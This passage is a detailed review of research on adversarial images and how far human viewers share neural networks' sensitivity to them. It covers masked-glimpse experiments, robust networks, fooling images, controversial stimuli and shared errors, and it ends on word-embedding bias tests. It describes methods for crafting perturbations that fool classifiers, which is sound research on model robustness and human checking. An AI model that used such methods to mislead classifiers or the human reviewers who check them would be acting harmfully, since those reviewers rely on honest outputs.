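### A glimpse, a mask and two controls

Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask of ten random high-contrast patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

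The glimpse was short for two reasons. With more time, people hardly ever confuse cats and dogs, so a small effect on their accuracy would be impossible to see. A brief view also leaves the brain little time to send signals back from later to earlier stages of visual processing, which these networks can't do.

Any added pattern might make a picture harder to recognise. To control for this, the researchers turned each adversarial pattern upside down and added it to the same picture. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of the two extra networks on at most about 1.5% of pictures. If people did worse with the original pattern than with the flipped one, a general loss of image quality could not be the reason.

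The flipped control doesn't account for which parts of the picture the pattern hides. The original pattern might cover the dog's muzzle, but upside down it would cover a patch of lawn. People would then make more mistakes with the original because it hid something useful, even if nothing about it looked like a cat.

A second control, the "false" condition, addresses this. The researchers took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, and altered it so that networks would classify it as a dog. Viewers still had to choose between "cat" and "dog", so every answer was wrong. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives viewers no reason to prefer either answer. If the alteration didn't affect their choice, they would pick "dog" half the time.

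People picked it significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was largest for hazards, then pets, then vegetables. It was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. The allowed change was slightly larger in this condition, at 40 levels.

People also made more errors on the adversarial pictures when the right answer was available. Each person completed one or more of the three groups, so the counts have different totals and there is no overall figure out of 38.

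| Group | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazards | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column matters more, but its counts are weaker evidence. If the direction of the pattern made no difference, 22 or more of 35 people would still do worse about 9% of the time. Averages over all the trials give stronger evidence because they also reflect how much worse each person did. By that measure, the difference from the flipped control was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for hazards (p = 0.05).

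Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give the size of this difference in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The adversarial pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped one (95% confidence interval). This result comes from their Experiment 1, which is the same experiment Elsayed and colleagues published five years earlier, not a replication. They say in their data statement that Elsayed and colleagues originally presented it, and the two papers report identical numbers of participants.

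### What happens when people have time

Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They offered little evidence for this. They invited readers to look at the examples, and they emailed 13 participants about a picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake.

Veerabadran and colleagues later showed the cat and dog pictures to 50 people recruited online, with no time limit. These viewers were mostly right, but they misjudged 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may therefore come from patterns that hide useful parts of the picture.

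Their next three experiments removed the time pressure and used smaller changes. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until they chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions showed the same object, any consistent preference had to come from the patterns added to them, and even a faint effect might show. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255, and the patterns came from attacks on six networks at once.

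In Experiment 2, each photograph showed the class that participants were asked about. For example, one version of a cat picture had a pattern that made networks more confident of "cat", and the other had a pattern that made them less confident. The 389 participants chose the first version 53% to 55% of the time (95% confidence interval). The question was natural, but participants might have chosen the first version because its pattern sharpened the cat while the other pattern blurred it.

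Experiment 3 used photographs of other things, such as an omelette. One version had a pattern that pushed the network towards "cat", and the other had the same pattern flipped left to right. The 396 participants chose the unflipped version 55% to 57% of the time. The two patterns were equally strong, but the unflipped one made the picture look more distorted, so participants might have chosen it for that reason. A further control experiment found that this did not explain their choices.

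Experiment 4 gave the best evidence that the pattern steers people towards a particular class. One version of the omelette had a pattern towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were asked to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. The 389 participants' choices shifted with the question, and they agreed with the networks 55% to 57% of the time. A preference for sharper or more distorted pictures would not explain this shift, because it would favour the same version under both questions. However, asking which omelette looks more like a cat is a strange question, and people may have interpreted it in different ways. Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

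These averages cover all four sizes of change. With a change of only 2 levels, participants in Experiment 4 agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the patterns agreed on 85.3%. If the pattern determined the answer on some trials and a coin toss determined it on the rest, these figures would mean that the pattern determined 4% of the people's answers and about 71% of the network's.

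An effect of two percentage points is detectable because each of several hundred people made 96 choices. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared for every target class in all three experiments, and the researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused it. Pictures that swayed people more also tended to sway an outside network more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

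None of these choices is an error, since neither omelette is a cat. The pair experiments show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but not that they make the same mistakes. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. Adversarial patterns of this size are a real but very weak common cause of error for a network and a person checking its labels at an ordinary pace, who would still catch nearly all of the network's mistakes.

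### Why the same pattern might sway both

One possible reason is that convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, which inspired their design. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by repeating Experiment 4 with patterns from convolutional models and from self-attention models, which divide the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. Self-attention models are not designed to imitate the eye or brain. People agreed with the convolutional models on 51.5% of trials and with the self-attention models on 52.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A brain-like design is therefore not necessary for the effect. The blurring layer was also unnecessary.

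A second possibility is that people and networks both rely on shape. In Experiment 5, 396 people compared two versions of the same photograph, each altered with a pattern from a different kind of model, and chose the one that looked more like the target class. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points. The self-attention model also relied on shape a little more often than the other kind when a picture's shape and texture conflicted (46.9% against 41.7%), and its patterns followed the edges in the photographs more closely.

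Shape probably explains only part of the effect. People's preferences correlated only weakly (0.16) with the strength of the edges in the patterns. The comparison also used only one set of models of each kind, and the kinds differed in more than their use of shape.

Veerabadran and colleagues favor the explanation that people and networks have both learned subtle statistical regularities in natural images, such as certain textures and contours that tend to occur together. This would explain why models with quite different designs can predict human choices. But they support it mainly by ruling out alternatives. A more direct test would be to train networks on images that lack a particular regularity and see whether their adversarial patterns stop swaying people.

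Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provide some evidence that such regularities exist. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still matches the label on average after an adversary has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

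$$E\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps a network classify images but a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it. A faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of dogs could be such a feature. A dog's ears are likely to be a robust feature, because a tiny change doesn't remove them, but the texture could be just as useful to the network. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind of feature.

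To find out whether non-robust features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looked entirely mislabelled. For example, they would take a picture of a dog, add a small pattern that made a network call it a cat, and label the result "cat". In one version, they relabelled each class by a fixed rule, so every dog became a "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

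The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 64.4% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. A network that had learned from what people can see would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random instead of by a fixed rule, the scores rose to 63.3% and 87.9%. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3% and 96.6%. So the small patterns contain information that helps to classify unaltered pictures.

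This also explains why adversarial images transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a pattern that reverses those features fools both. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned more from them were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for the original network.

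The explanation is harder to extend to people, because Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. People might be slightly sensitive to these features without knowing it, which would fit participants' feeling that their choices were arbitrary. Alternatively, an attack on several networks at once might add faint traces of features that people do use, such as contours. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities.

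Not all adversarial images depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that didn't transfer and that taught a new network nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. There is no reason to expect such blind spots to affect a person. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that a feature should count as truly useful only if it helps under several ways of training a network. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only the standard one.

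### Robust networks sway people much more

If non-robust features are what separates networks from people, then a network that can't rely on them should produce patterns that affect people more strongly. Adversarial training makes such networks. At each step, the program finds the most damaging small change to each training picture and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right label:

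$$\min_{\text{weights}} \; E\Big[\max_{\delta} \; \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared patterns from ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the ResNet-50 network. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a visual mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal was in it.

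They limited the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. By this measure, two ordinary ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and people can tolerate random noise up to about 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is less than the 32 levels that Elsayed and colleagues allowed but more than the maximum of 16 in the pair experiments.

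Patterns from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a limit of 30. With patterns from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the pattern was aimed at a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had hardly any effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

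The match between people and robust networks was imperfect. Images typically had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt people's answers as to disrupt a robust network's by the same amount. Patterns from the network with the most adversarial training disrupted people's answers less efficiently than those from a moderately trained one.

The weak effect of the ordinary network does not necessarily contradict the 2018 result, because the two tests differ. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks together, which favours features that many networks share, while Gaziv and colleagues used one network to design each pattern. Choosing among nine animals is also a less sensitive test than choosing between two almost identical pictures, so an effect of two or three percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

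McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found a similar contrast in neural network models that predict how strongly brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes respond to a picture. Small patterns that sharply changed one ordinary model's predictions often had little effect on another's, even when both models predicted real brain scans equally well. Patterns from robust networks transferred better and looked more meaningful. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not test whether these patterns changed what people saw, so their result supports the link to human vision only indirectly.

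Robust training does not, in general, make a network classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust networks on images designed to make the networks disagree with one another. Each network's answers matched people's only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

### When the picture itself has changed

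A 90% disruption rate may mean that the original labels no longer fit the altered images. If nearly everyone calls an altered picture of a dog a bird, the change may have turned it into a picture of a bird, in which case both the people and the network that answers "bird" are right.

Elsayed and colleagues assumed that the changes were too small to alter a picture's true class, so they scored each altered picture against the label people had given the original. The later test without a time limit supports this assumption for the cats and dogs, since unhurried viewers still gave the original label 86.5% of the time. A hurried viewer who called one of those cats a dog had made an error, and so had the networks. Elsayed and colleagues noted that studies aiming to fool unhurried people would need a better standard for the true class than human labels.

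This matters more for the robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original picture's label, and their longest viewing time was 800 milliseconds. Their results are strong evidence that people and robust networks respond to the same changes, but weaker evidence of joint errors, because the right label for the altered pictures is unclear.

Many tests of robustness assume that changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255 never changes what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes two pictures that contradict this assumption. Within that limit, an attack made a robust system label a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. When Fort showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people gave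 the same answers as the system. This is informal evidence from two selected pictures, but it shows that a standard test can count a network's answer as a failure when people would agree with it.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that were ambiguous to a network or that two networks classified differently, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. They collected 116,715 judgments of 19,943 images from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were either of the two intended digits. That figure includes images on which nearly everyone chose the same digit. With only about six judgments per image, a single dissenter could also make an image count as dividing people.

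The networks had helped to produce images of digits that people found ambiguous, but at first a network's uncertainty about an image barely predicted how much people would disagree about it. For one network design, the correlation between the two was only 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network on people's answers. The initial correlation may have been low partly because the images were all chosen from close to a boundary between digits.

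Wei and colleagues then adjusted a separate copy of a network to match each of 18 people's answers, and used pairs of these copies to design digits that two particular people would read differently. Compared with the original images, the share on which the two people gave the two intended digits, in either order, rose by about 3 percentage points. Among those cases, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. A pattern that sways one person may therefore not sway another, and averaging over many viewers can hide this.

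The practical way to count joint errors on altered pictures is to have a separate group of people label them without a time limit. If most of the group still see a dog in an altered picture of a dog, then a hurried viewer and a network that both answer "bird" have made a joint error. If most see a bird, the answer key should change, and neither judge was wrong. If the group is evenly split, the picture can still help show what sways people and networks, but it should not count as an error for either.

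## Checking whether the resemblance in vision survives stricter tests

### Guessing a network's label

Elsayed and colleagues built a model of the eye into their attack and still shifted people's answers by only a few percentage points. A year later, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported an apparently much closer resemblance between people and networks, using images that other researchers had made only to fool networks.

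Many of these were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. AlexNet, for example, labelled a golden blob "bagel". Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given surprising answers for some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images and, for each one, chose between the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time.

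People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" only because both the image and bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore used the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel", as the wrong option. In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels. One group guessed the network's label, while another answered the question "What is this?" Later experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading textures.

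Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the network more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated the average share of answers that matched the network's.

| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
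|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
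| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants were counted as agreeing with the network, yet on average they chose a different label from the network's for 90% of the images. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label groups matched the network on as many as half the images.

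Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. The probability that a random guesser gets $k$ matches is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^k\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

which gives 37.2% for exactly one match and 26.4% for two or more. A group of blindfolded participants would therefore score 26.4% plus half of 37.2%, or 45%, as Dujmović and colleagues point out. At the other end, if every participant had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% of them would count as agreeing. The measure is almost at its maximum while people still disagree with the network on nine images in ten.

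Zhou and Firestone used the number of people above chance because inattention and low motivation reduce raw agreement. This makes the number a reasonable test of whether people can do the task at all. It is good evidence that there is some agreement, but it provides little information about how much.

### How the wrong options change the answer

An average agreement of 10% is still about five times the chance rate, but a few images account for much of it. The image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and the one it labelled "computer keyboard" has repeating rectangles. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance, and for at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common answer was not the network's label. However, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth out of 48 on average, so people found it more plausible than most.

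Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out labels that obviously didn't fit and guessing among the rest. They tested this on 200 people with ten of the images. Half the participants chose between the network's label and three random ones. For the other half, the researchers replaced the random labels with objects that share a visible feature with the image. For example, the network labels an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

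When the three alternatives were chosen at random, participants picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. Someone who could rule out two of the alternatives and guessed between the other two labels would score 50%. When the alternatives were competing labels, participants picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had given its label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the competing ones.

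Zhou and Firestone's second experiment may answer this objection only in part. It set the network's first choice of label against its second, and the two could be close, as with "bagel" and "pretzel". But when a network gives 99% of its probability to one label, its second choice comes from the remaining 1% and may not be the alternative that a person would find most tempting.

The figure of 28.5% isn't the true level of agreement either, because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye, and for some images there may be labels that fit better than the network's. In another of their experiments, agreement fell significantly below chance when competing options were offered. A separate group should have proposed the labels, so that the researchers did not control how tempting the wrong options were. Still, the comparison shows that people's choices depended heavily on the available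 options, while the network's did not.

Agreement between people and the network also depended on the image. The fooling images came in sets of five per label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a group of people which image in each set looked most and least like the labelled object. Other participants then agreed with the network far more often than chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network had a similar idea of a penguin, other images that the network confidently labelled "penguin" should have looked like penguins to people too.

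The researchers also made their own static images by adjusting random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a confident label. People matched these images to their labels at chance, and did no better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone used static images made by a different method, many of which have a small object-like shape near the middle.

In 2018, attacking many networks at once had been key to affecting people. Dujmović and colleagues therefore collected 20 fooling images that ten networks classified confidently and mostly in the same way. Pairs of networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when people had competing options. An image can therefore fool many networks in the same way even though people rarely choose the same label.

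The finding that remains after stricter tests is that people can see, once they are given the options, what might have led a network to its label. Zhou and Firestone doubted that participants recognised most of the images. They compared the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which is different from thinking that it is one. This ability could help a person anticipate a network's mistakes, but someone who guesses that the machine called a blob a bagel hasn't mistaken it for a bagel. Most fooling images also have no correct label, so agreement on them can't count as a joint error.

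### Fooling a network without fooling people

Pictures of real objects have a correct label, and some attacks change them far more than a faint pattern would. "Unrestricted" attacks recolour parts of a photograph or redraw it with an image generator, and their developers have often called the results imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and asked 346 people to rate real and altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

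People noticed the changes from all six attacks, and an attack's success against the network did not reliably predict how real its pictures looked. Natural Color Fool fooled the network on 92% of pictures, but its pictures received the lowest average realism rating, −1.69. AdvPP, which subtly sharpens edges, had the highest average of the six, −0.52, but fooled the network on only 8% of pictures. Even its pictures looked clearly less real than the unaltered ones in the same experiment, which averaged 0.59.

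These ratings measure whether people notice an alteration, not whether they misidentify the object, so *SCOOTER* can't give a rate of joint errors. But a person who notices that a picture looks tampered with has a reason to check the network's label, even without knowing what the network got wrong.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports how well six people classified photographs partly hidden by geometric shapes, choosing among ten classes. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while networks' accuracy often fell sharply even at the easy level. Because the test used only six people and 25 photographs per level, it is mainly a check that the objects were still recognisable.

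### Pictures that make two networks disagree

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether networks classify as people do, because a good network and a person are both right about most of them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes creating pictures that two networks classify differently. The two networks can't both be right about a picture, so people's answers always count against at least one of them.

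Reznik and colleagues applied this idea to four adversarially trained networks. Earlier attempts had adjusted pixels directly, but when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the result. Reznik and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a network trained to generate pictures that resemble ImageNet photographs. Its inputs are a list of 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes, such as part lion and part race car. If $x(u)$ is the picture generated from inputs $u$, the aim is to minimise

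$$L(u) = -\log f_1(A \mid x(u)) - \log f_2(B \mid x(u))$$

where $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the first network's probability for class $A$ and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the second network's probability for class $B$. $L$ is close to zero only if the first network is almost certain of "lion" and the second is almost certain of "race car". An evolutionary search generates 22 pictures at a time, finds the ones with the lowest $L$ and draws its next inputs from around them, for up to 500 rounds.

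The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes give 56 ways to assign a different class to each network in a pair. Reznik and colleagues kept three pictures for each combination, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two networks' labels with no time limit. Every picture received ten judgments. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' labels predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and did no better on the pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way.

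The researchers selected these pictures because the networks disagreed on them, which fixed the networks' average score in advance. Viewers had two options, so every answer matched exactly one of the two networks, and the four scores had to average 50%.

But the selection did not force each network to score close to 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one of the networks, with a realistic amount of inconsistency, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the pictures made to set it against the others. The result with real viewers therefore shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the rest. It does not show how often the networks fail, because two networks that both matched people on 95% of generated pictures could still each match them on only half of the few pictures where the two disagreed.

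Scores on pictures made for other networks are more informative, because the design of the pictures doesn't fix them in advance. On pictures designed to make two of the other networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These matched an individual viewer 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers matched each other 81.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the one with a majority of nine, because a majority predicts people better than a single person does.

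With two options, guessing gives a rate of 50%. If one judge copied the other on some pictures and guessed on the rest, a rate of 67.3% would mean copying on about 35% of the pictures, and a rate of 81.3% would mean copying on about 63%. By this measure, the networks' resemblance to people was a little over half of people's resemblance to each other. More robust networks were not noticeably closer to people. All these pictures came from a search for ones that robust networks disagree about, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

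The test can find errors that only the networks make, but it can't find errors that a network shares with the majority of people, and this limit matters for human checkers. The pictures have no true label apart from what people see in them, so people's answers serve as the answer key.

### When people and models miss the same questions

Finding errors that people and networks share requires images that have an independent answer key and that nobody selected because networks disagreed on them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways and tested them on 58 models and on 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. The best models were far more accurate than the best people on photographs covered with stickers or geometric shapes. But people were about as good as the best models on photographs broken into bent vertical lines,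 and beat all of them at the strongest level of distortion.

Error consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that models have improved without becoming more human-like. The lower values support this, but 0.4 is not obviously low, since pairs of people averaged 0.33 in the 2020 experiments, which used different pictures. Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can be.

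*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who saw the same pictures under different viewing conditions. The researchers took 960 questions about pictures from ten existing tests and reduced each to two possible answers. The main comparison used 100 people recruited online. A picture stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds or until the viewer moved on, and viewers saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it.

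| Viewing time | Question first shown | Accuracy | κ between one person and the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 ms | Before the picture | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Unhurried | After the picture | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Unhurried | Before the picture | 81.0% | 0.63 |

These differences are large enough to change whether some models beat people. Of the 20 models, 13 beat people who only glimpsed the picture, but only 6 beat people who could take their time and already knew the question.

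Six of the models were dual encoders, which generally convert the picture and each possible answer into lists of numbers separately, then choose the answer whose numbers best match the picture's. The other 14 fed the picture and the question together into a language model. A dual encoder processes the picture before the question can influence it, so Kang and colleagues thought its errors might resemble those of people who glimpsed the picture before seeing the question.

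To check, they counted the questions that either the model or the majority of viewers got right, but not both, and divided by the number expected if the model's errors fell at random. This ratio is approximately $1 - \kappa$. For example, SigLIP, a dual encoder, differed from the glimpsing viewers on about 370 questions, when about 430 would be expected. The ratio is roughly 0.87, so κ is about 0.13.

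Five of the six dual encoders best matched the people who only glimpsed the picture, and the sixth best matched those who saw the question before glimpsing the picture. Of the other 14 models, the 3 least accurate also best matched viewers who had only a glimpse, and the remaining 11 best matched unhurried viewers.

Accuracy alone could produce this pattern. The dual encoders missed 36% to 43% of the questions, while glimpsing viewers missed 33% and unhurried viewers who knew the question missed 19%. A weak model's errors can therefore overlap more with those of the glimpsing viewers. Kang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty for people, which keeps the model's accuracy but removes any finer resemblance. After shuffling, every model looked more like the glimpsing viewers. Five of the six dual encoders had real results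 within the range that shuffling produced, so accuracy and question difficulty are enough to explain their resemblance to the glimpsing viewers.

Nine of the other 14 models, including all the strongest, resembled unhurried viewers more than shuffling predicts, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Kang and colleagues paired dual encoders with stronger models and removed questions until both models in each pair were equally accurate. In just 6 of the 16 pairs, the stronger model still best matched the unhurried viewers who knew the question. The best match for most individual models was also uncertain, because each majority answer came from only four to nine people.

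Kang and colleagues made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, divide each picture into 16 pieces instead of 1,280. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, but its errors best matched those of unhurried viewers who saw the question after the picture, rather than those of viewers who only glimpsed it. Losing visual detail is therefore not enough to reproduce the effect of a glimpse.

Kang and colleagues draw no conclusion about shared mechanisms, and their design would not support one because they recorded which questions each judge missed but not why. The two kinds of model also differ in training data and size, and viewers who see the question after the picture have to rely on memory as well as sight.

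The overlap still matters to someone using a person to check a model, because more than half of the best model's errors were ones that most unhurried viewers would not have caught. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate of the 20 models, missed roughly 62 of the 960 questions. On 28 of those, most unhurried viewers who knew the question answered correctly, which leaves about 34 that both the model and most viewers missed. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 7 at most.

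Some of those 34 may reflect mistakes in the answer keys, and others may involve details too small to see, because viewers couldn't zoom in. But hard questions alone can produce an excess of this size. The models seldom missed the same easy questions. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of these viewers answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest language-based models.

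Models from a few years ago may have resembled people less. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from around the time of GPT-4V on 851 questions about charts. The models' accuracy on individual questions was somewhat correlated with people's, but for every model this correlation was well below the one between two halves of the human data.

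### A shared sensitivity with different verdicts

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. This is nearly true of people's verdicts on clear pictures, but Veerabadran and colleagues showed that people are still slightly sensitive to such changes. A simple model shows how people can have this sensitivity and still rarely be fooled.

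Suppose a person adds up noisy evidence and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a faint adversarial pattern adds 0.05 to the total. When the picture favours neither answer, as in the experiments with omelettes, the pattern raises the share of "cat" answers from 50% to 52%. When the picture is a clear dog, with an average total of −3, the pattern raises the error rate only from 0.13% to 0.16%. If the same pattern adds 5 to a network's total, the network calls the clear dog a cat 98% of the time. The pattern pushes both the person and the network towards "cat", but they nearly always give different answers for the clear dog.

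Gaziv and colleagues found that robust networks' patterns can change most people's answers, so these networks need a further explanation. Reznik and colleagues suggest that adversarial training determines a network's answers only for images very close to natural photographs. Their four networks had trained on changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. This training can make a network sensitive to many of the features that people use, but it doesn't determine where "lion" should end and "race car" begin in pictures far from any photograph. People still largely agree about those pictures, but each network can draw the boundary somewhere else.

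In the simple model, a shared sensitivity has more effect when the evidence is weak. If the average total for a dog is −0.5 instead of −3, the same faint pattern raises the person's error rate from 30.9% to 32.6%. Shared patterns are therefore most likely to add joint errors on pictures that people find hard, where difficulty alone produces many joint errors.

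## Auditing models for social biases learned from human writing

A stereotype common in LLM training text could lead a person and a model to the same wrong judgment. For example, a recruiter and a screening model might both reject a good applicant because of her name.

### How usage becomes geometry

A language model turns words into lists of numbers, called vectors. In the oldest and simplest version, a word embedding, each word has one fixed vector of around 300 numbers, which a program calculates from the words that surround it in a large body of text. "Nurse" and "doctor" occur near many of the same words, so their vectors point in similar directions. If writers mention women more often around "nurse" than around "engineer", the vector for "nurse" ends up closer to the vector for "woman" than the vector for "engineer" does, even if nobody writes that nursing is women's work.

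Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, turned this closeness into a measure, the Word Embedding Association Test. It takes two sets of target words, such as flowers ($X$) and insects ($Y$), and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant ($A$) and unpleasant ($B$) ones. Each target word $w$ gets a score:

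$$s(w,A,B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

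Suppose "rose" scores 0.30, "daisy" 0.10, "moth" 0 and "wasp" −0.20. The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.18, so $d$ is about 1.7. This means little with only four words, because they can be split into two equal sets in just six ways, and a random split would produce a difference this large one time in six. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used 25 flowers and 25 insects, and the probability of getting a difference as large as theirs by chance was below one in ten million.

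They took their words from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. People are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how much more strongly people associate flowers than insects with pleasantness.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
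|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
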